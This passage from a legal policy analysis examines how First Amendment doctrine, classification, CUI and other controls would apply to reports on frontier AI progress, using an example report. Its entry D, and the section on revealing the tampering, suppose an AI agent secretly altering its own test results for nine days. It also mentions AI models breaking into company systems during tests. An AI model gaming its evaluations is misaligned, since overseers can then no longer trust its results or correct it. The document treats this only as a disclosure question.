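The reply is that a written method, like a chemistry textbook, has an effect only because a reader understands it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on helping terrorist groups regulated conduct, even when the help consisted of teaching. The Supreme Court disagreed and applied a more demanding test, because the law restricted speech based on what it communicated. The government still won, because the Court accepted that even peaceful training could free up resources for violence and didn't require proof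 of an imminent attack.

*Holder* therefore does help a government that wants to control AI methods, though less than it may appear to. The plaintiffs wanted to work directly with designated terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that they remained free to speak independently. That makes them closer to Edler than to a scientist who publishes a paper for anyone to read.

AI weakens the distinction between code and prose. A coding agent can often turn a clear description of a training method into a working program, so a paragraph of English now does some of what only source code used to do. The government could argue that this makes the paragraph a tool. If a court agreed, the government could regulate most engineering papers on the same grounds, which is a good reason for a court to hesitate.

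### People who receive a leak

During a labor dispute in Pennsylvania, someone illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials. The tape reached Fredric Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. Federal law prohibited people from disclosing a recording they had reason to know was made illegally. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. Vopper had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had used it to report on a matter of public concern.

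The decision is narrow. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to emphasize the unusual facts, which included an apparent threat of violence on the tape. The Court also left open whether the government could punish someone for disclosing trade secrets.

### Companies forbidden to describe their dealings with the government

The FBI can demand customer records from a communications company through a national security letter and forbid the company to reveal that it received one. In *Under Seal v. Jefferson Sessions* (2022), the Ninth Circuit treated this ban as content-based and applied strict scrutiny, but upheld it.

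In 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report it wanted to publish, giving only the total numbers of national security letters and surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI said the details were classified. Congress later let companies publish such totals in broad ranges that include zero, such as 0 to 499, but Twitter wanted to give exact numbers or narrower ranges. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), Judges Bress and VanDyke sided with the government.

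In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let the government stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national security requests it had received. Judge Bress, writing for the court, applied strict scrutiny. After reading classified FBI declarations, he accepted that adversaries could use precise totals to work out which platforms the government was watching and which were safe to use. Judge VanDyke thought the unclassified evidence was enough on its own. The digital rights group EFF called the ruling a "new low in judicial deference". The Supreme Court declined to review it, so it remains binding in California, where several frontier developers are based.

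Ordinary censorship systems must follow procedures that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Any restraint before court review must be brief, review must be quick, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Bress held that Twitter wasn't entitled to exactly these procedures because it had learned the numbers from the government.

He relied partly on *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), about a Florida law that barred grand jury witnesses from ever revealing their testimony. The Supreme Court held that once the grand jury's term ended, witnesses could disclose what they had known before testifying. It left in place the ban on disclosing what other witnesses had said.

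The banking model bars a company from disclosing examiners' findings but not its own figures. This divides information in almost the same way, so a version for AI would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The NSA could plausibly bar a company from disclosing how its model scored on the agency's classified benchmarks, but not the results of the company's own tests of that model.

Informal government requests can also violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but told distributors which ones it found objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. A developer that the government pressured into silence could make a similar argument, but it would need evidence of a threat, which a friendly phone call from the NSA might not provide.

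### Companies compelled to report

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. A law that compels a particular message changes what the speaker says, so it is content-based and ordinarily faces strict scrutiny.

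Courts apply a much easier test to some required business disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require companies to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech, as long as the requirement is reasonable and doesn't impose an undue burden. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, that California required pregnancy centers to post, because the notice wasn't about the centers' own services and abortion was plainly controversial.

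A later California law made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) held that these reports weren't commercial speech because they weren't advertisements, the companies had no economic reason to write them, and they revealed opinions on contentious subjects. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed because California could have informed consumers in narrower ways. He didn't decide whether a state could make companies describe their enforcement systems without reference to those subjects.

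This makes progress metrics safer to demand than opinions. A figure such as the share of computing power that agents use without human direction doesn't reveal a company's position on anything. ARI's question about whether human review is "meaningful" requires more judgment, and a duty to explain how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe would be closer still to the reports in *X Corp.*

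A developer could object that a confidential filing isn't an advertisement either, so even a requirement to report plain numbers should get strict scrutiny. Smith's reasoning partly supports this, since he rejected the idea that everything a business must disclose about its activities is commercial speech. But the argument would threaten much ordinary financial reporting, and courts would probably look for a way to avoid that. Confidentiality would also help the government, because X complained partly that the reports would expose companies to public backlash.

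### Classifying AI research or licensing models

Mark and Scher apply these doctrines to two ways of controlling AI. The first is to classify private AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does with information about nuclear weapons. They conclude that enforcing such a system against publication would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would need hard evidence of direct and immediate danger. In September 2025, they thought no such evidence existed. Since then, AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. Those incidents strengthen the case for controlling models, but they don't show that publishing research causes immediate harm.

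The second is approval regulation, under which a developer needs permission to release a model. Mark and Scher think this would probably survive if the law had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and made the government justify each refusal. They admit that judges might find the safety tests content-based, because the tests examine what models write. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, and Mark and Scher think *Holder* would help it do so.

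Their distinction seems right. A license to release a model covers a product people can use, while a license to publish a progress metric would cover only speech. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June 2026 directive to Anthropic might have led a court to discuss the boundary between the two, but the company dropped the suit before any ruling.

### Publishing the speedup

Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department forbid developers to publish research speedups, and the department ordered the example developer not to release entry A, the figure of 2.5. The order would be a content-based prior restraint on information the company had learned by itself. It wouldn't matter that the speech was only a number. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California rule that by default kept minors from seeing how many likes a post had, and held that the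 rule probably violated the First Amendment.

The government would have to explain how publishing the figure causes harm. A foreign government would have to read the figure, believe it, spend more on AI because of it, and then build something dangerous, so the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. Even under ordinary strict scrutiny, the developer could point to less restrictive measures, such as better security for its weights and methods, which a rival would need to catch up.

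The figure is also evidence in a political argument. Congress and several states are considering laws on AI research automation, and voters can't judge those laws well if the government hides how far automation has gone. Courts are especially suspicious when officials suppress facts that people could use to criticize government policy.

*Twitter v. Garland* is the best precedent for the government. It shows that publishing a total can be dangerous even without technical detail, and that judges will defer to officials' factual judgments about national security. But Twitter's figures came from the government and bore directly on where the government was conducting surveillance. To make a comparable case about a speedup figure, officials would need unusually specific intelligence, such as evidence that a hostile government had decided to attack a data center if the figure passed a certain level.

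### Revealing the tampering

If a company's employee tells a reporter that an AI agent altered its own test results and that nobody noticed for nine days, *Snepp* doesn't apply, because the employee never promised the government anything. The company might sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although whistleblower laws could protect an employee who took the same facts to a regulator.

Congress could try to make the disclosure a crime. Punishment afterwards isn't a prior restraint, so the government would avoid the heaviest presumption of unconstitutionality, but the law would still be content-based. A law that covered only detailed instructions for exploiting an uncorrected flaw would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, since a company can fix the flaw before the public learns how it worked. It would be much harder to defend a law against revealing that the incident happened,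 because it would mostly protect the company from embarrassment.

### Printing a leaked filing

If an official leaks the whole report after the developer files it in confidence, the government could discipline the official and perhaps prosecute. The newspaper that receives the report has made no promise to keep it confidential. If the newspaper didn't help obtain it illegally, *Bartnicki* should protect its right to print entries A, B and D, which all concern public safety or public policy. The government would also struggle to get an injunction, since it couldn't get one even for the classified Pentagon Papers.

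Entry C is riskier for the newspaper because the training method is a trade secret, and *Bartnicki* left open whether the First Amendment protects publishing trade secrets. An editor could avoid most of the risk, and still tell most readers everything they wanted to know, by reporting that the method cuts compute by two thirds without explaining how it works.

### Publishing the training method

Under current law, the developer can publish entry C at any time, because the export rules exclude published information. If Congress removed that exclusion and required a license, the result would depend on how the developer shared the method. The table applies the Justice Department's 1981 analysis, which concerned military technology.

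| What the developer does | Would a license requirement probably survive? |
|---|---|
| Agrees to teach the method to a foreign AI company | Yes, because the advice is part of a joint project, as in Edler's case |
| Sends foreign companies technical details to promote a sale | Probably, because commercial speech gets less protection |
| Posts a paper for anyone to read | Not usually, unless there is a grave and immediate threat to national security |

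The government's case for control would be weaker for a general training method than for a missile part, because most people would use the method for ordinary products. The 1981 lawyers accepted that their answer might change for data with only military uses. A method useful only for building AI cyberweapons would be easier to control, even if it appeared in a published paper.

Timing would matter more than any of these distinctions. In 1984 the Office of Legal Counsel said it could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain. Officials who wanted to stop the paper would have to go to court before the developer posted it, but unless developers had to submit papers for review, officials would probably not learn of it until it was posted.

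## Whether these controls damage oversight less than classification

A control can be constitutional and still stop people from checking what the government and AI companies are doing. For any one document, intermediate controls usually do less of this harm than classification because more people can read the information. But officials can apply many of these controls more easily than classification, often with fewer rules about when to stop, so the total harm can still be large. Informal requests may be worse for oversight than classification, because overseers may not know there is anything to look for.

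### What each overseer can see

The table shows roughly what six kinds of overseers can see or do in the United States. "Safeguards-type statute" means a law modeled on section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, and "confidential filing" means a report like Form PF.

| Control | Congress | Courts | Auditors and inspectors general | Whistleblowers | Outside researchers | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
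| Classification | Members need no clearance, but their staff do | Can review secrecy, but usually defer to officials | Inspectors general have access; outside auditors need clearances | Protected only in certain official channels | Need a clearance | Can request declassification |
| CUI | Access | Access; a marking doesn't decide a FOIA case | Access for a lawful government purpose | Most federal employees have protection, sometimes even with the press | Access if an agency agrees | FOIA, unless an exemption applies |
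| Safeguards-type statute | Access for authorized committees | Can review decisions to withhold | Access, usually after a background check | Protected with inspectors general; less certain with the press | Rarely pass the "need to know" test | Only the facts that the law keeps public |
| Export control | Committees can ask for licensing records | Little ordinary review of the agency's decisions | Foreign auditors may need licenses | May tell US officials | Foreigners may lose access | Can read anything already published |
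| Confidential filing | Access if it keeps the filing confidential | Limited access | The agency's inspector general has access | Depends on the law and the employer | Totals only | Totals only |
| ISAC | No automatic access | Can order disclosure in a lawsuit | No automatic access | Few special protections | Usually none | Whatever the center publishes |
| Informal request | Learns of it only if someone mentions it | Often have no decision to review | Can investigate if they hear of it | May have no document to show | Lose information without knowing why | May never hear of it |

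The table can't show how often officials use each control, which matters as much as how strict it is.

### The case for lighter controls

Security clearances slow overseers down. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes a backlog at the Department of Homeland Security in clearances for state, local and private-sector people. The department cut the backlog by 60%, partly by prioritizing requests. If an AI safety report were classified, a state regulator or an outside auditor might face a similar wait. If the report were CUI instead, an agency could share it with them as soon as they had a lawful purpose.

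The penalties for disclosure are usually lighter too. Sensitive Security Information is the Transportation Security Administration's label for unclassified information about transport security. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), people don't need a clearance to see it, and disclosing it can lead to civil but not criminal penalties. An employee who isn't sure whether a document is sensitive has less to fear from discussing it with an auditor.

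Lighter controls can also make information easier to publish. The SEC publishes totals from Form PF every quarter, and the Federal Reserve released Silicon Valley Bank's confidential documents seven weeks after the bank failed. Under a 2006 law, anyone can request SSI more than three years old, and officials must release it unless the Secretary of Homeland Security decides in writing that it still needs protection. Classified information, by contrast, can easily stay secret for 10 or 25 years.

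For a single document, these advantages will often make such controls less damaging to oversight than classification. But they don't guarantee openness. The White House hasn't published its framework for testing new AI models, even though the framework is unclassified.

### Rules that come with classification

Classification keeps more people out, but it also comes with more rules for the officials who use it. Obama's 2009 order includes these:

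- Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to delay the release of something that doesn't need protection.
- Each document must identify the person who classified it, give a reason, and say when the classification ends. If the official can't choose an earlier date, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. Nothing may stay classified indefinitely.
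- Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, unless an exemption applies.
- Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments.
- ISOO, which also oversees CUI, can inspect agencies and order them to declassify information that they classified in violation of the order. An agency can appeal to the president.
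- If someone has already requested a document under FOIA, officials can classify it only with the personal involvement of a senior official, one document at a time.

The last rule makes it harder for officials to label a document sensitive only after someone requests it and its release would embarrass them. ClearanceJobs' *CUI the New Trap for Security Clearance Holders* (2023) describes a "small but pervasive pattern" of security officials calling documents CUI only after a disclosure had caused trouble. It gives no count, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

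CUI has more of these rules than its critics sometimes suggest. In September 2026, ISOO told agencies to put a specific end date or event on all CUI, inspect their own programs every year, and tell everyone authorized to hold a document the result of any challenge to its marking.

The protections are still weaker. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Challenges to designation of information as CUI* requires people to keep following a marking while they challenge it. Only authorized holders can use the formal challenge process, so a journalist who has never seen the document can't. The journalist can file a FOIA request and sue if the agency refuses, which may well be a better remedy than the classification panel.

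The other intermediate controls vary more in their protections. Section 147 requires the minimum necessary restrictions but sets no general expiry date. Export controls have no equivalent of the 25-year rule for secret technology. An informal request can have none of these protections.

### How well the rules work

The classification system has good written rules, but agencies often don't follow them. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% is not the share of documents that should have been public. The inspectors also reviewed nine of the guides that tell employees what to classify, and found deficiencies in eight.

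The appeals panel is much too slow for information about AI progress. It decided 14 declassification appeals that year and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, deciding them all would take about 86 years, although the panel also closes some appeals without a decision. One of the 14 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and its case number dates from 2014. LLRX's *Unlocking History* found that appeals routinely take more than a decade, by which time a figure for how fast AI was speeding up research would be mainly of historical interest.

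When the panel does rule, it often sides at least partly with the person asking. It released more information from 26 of the 33 documents it reviewed in 2024. In an older count, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, it had done so for 64% of 1,195 documents. These figures show that an outside reviewer can correct quite a few mistakes, but not that agencies overclassify most things, because people probably appeal the refusals they think are weakest.

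The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) changed the declassification appeals process in August 2026. More than half of the waiting appeals exist because agencies missed their deadlines, according to the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the new procedures, set out in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), the appeals panel can send these cases back to the agencies. An agency that failed to answer a request within a year then gets another year, which is a lenient response to a missed deadline. The panel will also use its rulings as precedents, which could settle many similar cases at once.

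Agencies were supposed to issue policies for the CUI program by the end of 2020, but only half of the 82 agencies in ISOO's survey had done so by the end of September 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish in December 2029, and even the National Archives, which houses ISOO, was still working on its policy. The Commerce Department, which would hold any reports sent to CAISI, said it had completed its policy and its main safeguards.

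### The uranium spill in Erwin, Tennessee

A 2006 accident shows how much a label with few rules can hide. On March 6, about nine gallons of highly enriched uranium solution spilled at Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for Navy reactors. Nobody was hurt, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* said the spill could have caused a nuclear chain reaction. The plant stayed closed for seven months.

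The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated an accident at a nuclear plant and changed the company's license. It gave the public 20 days to request a hearing on the changes. Nobody did, because officials had stamped the notice "official use only" and kept it from the public (Wald 2007, *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*).

The commission was withholding every document about Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies, another company that made fuel for the Navy. CBS News reported that the withheld material included more than 1,740 documents from the commission's public archive, as well as papers about the secrecy policy itself. People who wanted to object to the policy couldn't read it. Much of the withheld material, including safety records, had nothing to do with the companies' work for the Navy.

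The secret came out because the commission had to report serious incidents to Congress and included the spill in its annual report. The Associated Press reported on the policy in May 2007. After a congressional inquiry, the commission released documents about the spill that July. They included the order changing the company's license, which didn't identify any current security issues, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007).

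On August 31, the commission told its staff to release the other documents where possible. They had about 1,900 to review and expected the work to last until at least May 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to release documents*. Officials could apply the policy to every document at once, but undoing it would take most of a year.

The Erwin case is strong evidence against loosely defined labels, but weaker evidence against CUI as it works today. The Erwin policy predates the CUI program, which requires a legal basis for each category. It also wasn't an application of section 147, so Congress's limits on Safeguards Information didn't apply. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agency asking every frontier developer to stop discussing a broad subject, without publishing the request.

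### Misuse of Sensitive Security Information

The TSA's SSI label had a legal basis and published rules, but the agency still misused it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had no guidance on what counted as SSI or who could decide. An internal TSA board described decisions as "ad-hoc, marked by confusion and disagreement". Congress responded in part with the three-year release rule.

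A July 2014 report by the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform concluded that the TSA had improperly used the Sensitive Security Information (SSI) label to avoid releasing information. In one case, news organizations requested a video of Representative Jason Chaffetz going through airport security. The TSA's SSI office found nothing sensitive in it, but other officials blurred the part where a screener patted him down.

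The agency was also sometimes lax about the label when publicity suited it. It posted body scanner images on its blog after its SSI office had said they were protected, then withheld 2,000 similar images from a privacy group that requested them under FOIA.

Some of the committee's evidence came from Andrew Colsky, a former director of the SSI office, who had heard part of it secondhand. Emails support his account of the video, though, and the deputy director described similar problems. The committee said the TSA improved significantly after the investigation. But a later Homeland Security inspector general's report accused the agency of "abusing its stewardship" of the program, according to POGO's *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*.

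These cases make it plausible that officials overuse markings that are easy to apply, but they don't show how often. ISOO reported that 1,661 officials had the authority to make original classification decisions in 2024. That number doesn't measure how much gets classified, because many more employees can mark documents that reuse classified information. For CUI, ISOO asked agencies about their policies and safeguards, not how many documents they marked. The House committee recommended that agencies track and report their use of unclassified labels. Without such counts, nobody can tell whether CUI is replacing unnecessary classification or restricting documents that agencies would otherwise have released.

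### Which disclosures whistleblower law protects

The TSA's label also led to a whistleblower case. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the agency planned to remove marshals from certain flights despite warnings of a hijacking plot. Members of Congress objected, and the Department of Homeland Security dropped the plan, calling it a mistake. In 2006 the TSA labeled the information SSI and fired MacLean for disclosing it.

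The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection covers disclosures to the press unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs. The government argued that the TSA's regulations counted as such a law. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2013, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the whistleblower, Robert MacLean, in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

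The ruling gives intermediate controls a clear advantage over classification for many federal whistleblowers. A CUI marking alone shouldn't defeat the act's protection, although the law behind the marking might. Protection depends on who is talking and whom they tell:

- A CAISI employee who told a reporter that colleagues had ignored a serious danger would have a good claim to protection if the information was unclassified and no statute prohibited its release. The Trade Secrets Act would be a problem if the employee also revealed entry C's training method. If the information was classified, the employee would have to use an authorized channel, such as an inspector general.
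- NSA employees have separate protections for reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. These don't cover the press, even for unclassified information.
- Employees of federal contractors have protection when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to Congress, inspectors general and some other officials, but not to the press.
- A frontier developer's employees have no general federal whistleblower law. California's SB 53 protects those responsible for critical safety risks when they warn state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

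Another federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. It would let an engineer give officials technical details from the example report if the details were evidence of a crime, but not just because officials would find them interesting.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover AI companies directly. It would protect workers who reported security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. A confidentiality agreement couldn't waive those rights. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

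Even that bill would do little for entry A, the 2.5-fold speedup. Fast research isn't illegal, and the figure alone doesn't describe a specific danger. Whistleblower laws are much better suited to entry D, in which an AI agent altered its test results, especially if managers knew about the weakness and did nothing.

### The example report under each control

Controls on a private developer's figures are often better compared with what the company already discloses than with classification. The company may already be keeping the figures secret, in which case a confidential filing would give overseers new information. But a control that stops a company from publishing deprives overseers of information they would otherwise have had.

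Entry A shows the difference most clearly. With a quarterly filing, officials could track the speedup, Congress could request it, and the public might get totals or alerts. If the developer voluntarily gave the figure to CAISI and officials marked it CUI, Congress and state regulators could see it, but FOIA's exemption for business information would probably keep it from journalists. If an agency measured the speedup itself and classified the result, far fewer people could see it, but they would at least have a marked document with a declassification date. If officials informally asked the developer to stop publishing the figure, they might not collect it themselves, and Congress might not know that anything had changed. For this entry, the informal request is probably slightly worse for oversight than classification.

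Entry B, that 60% of experiments run without human review, matters more to safety regulators and auditors. They could receive the figure as CUI or in a confidential filing, along with an explanation of what the company counts as review. An ISAC would be a poor place for it because no overseer has automatic access. Export controls don't cover the figure alone, but if Congress extended them to it, some of the foreign researchers best able to interpret the figure could be denied access.

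Secrecy about entry C does the least harm, because very few overseers need the method itself.

Entry D is closest to the Erwin spill because it combines a security weakness with an accident that people have good reason to know about. A Safeguards-type statute could protect the technical details and still require the company to disclose the incident. CUI would let an agency share the details with other authorities, but it wouldn't require anyone to tell the public. Classifying the whole account would keep out most of the independent auditors who could check whether the company had fixed the problem.

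### Safeguards that would change these results

Most of the differences come from particular rules, which lawmakers could add to any of these controls:

1. Every restriction ends on a fixed date unless a named official extends it in writing. One year would be reasonable for entry A. The public would get the figure late, but early enough to compare it with what companies and officials had said.
2. People outside the agency can appeal to an independent reviewer, and the restriction lapses if nobody answers within, say, 60 days. The classification panel's backlog shows why a missed deadline needs a consequence.
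3. Officials notify Congress within days of using a new restriction or making an informal request, and the relevant committees can see the information. In the Erwin case, this could have exposed the policy years earlier.
4. Agencies publish how many restrictions and requests they have issued, extended and lifted. The counts wouldn't reveal a company's speedup, but a sudden increase would give reporters and legislators something to ask about.
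5. Nobody may withhold the rule itself, the fact that a serious incident happened, or a notice of the public's legal rights.
6. Officials can't punish people for disclosing information before it had a label. They could still protect the remaining copies if the information turned out to be dangerous.
7. Employees of AI companies can report dangers to inspectors general, regulators and Congress whatever the label says.

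These rules would slow officials down a little, and notices to Congress could leak. An emergency exception could let officials act first and send the notice within a few days. Informal requests would become less convenient, but their convenience also makes them hard to oversee. Prompt notice to Congress would probably be the most useful single safeguard, because a committee can't ask for a document, question an official or challenge an expiry date until it knows a restriction exists.
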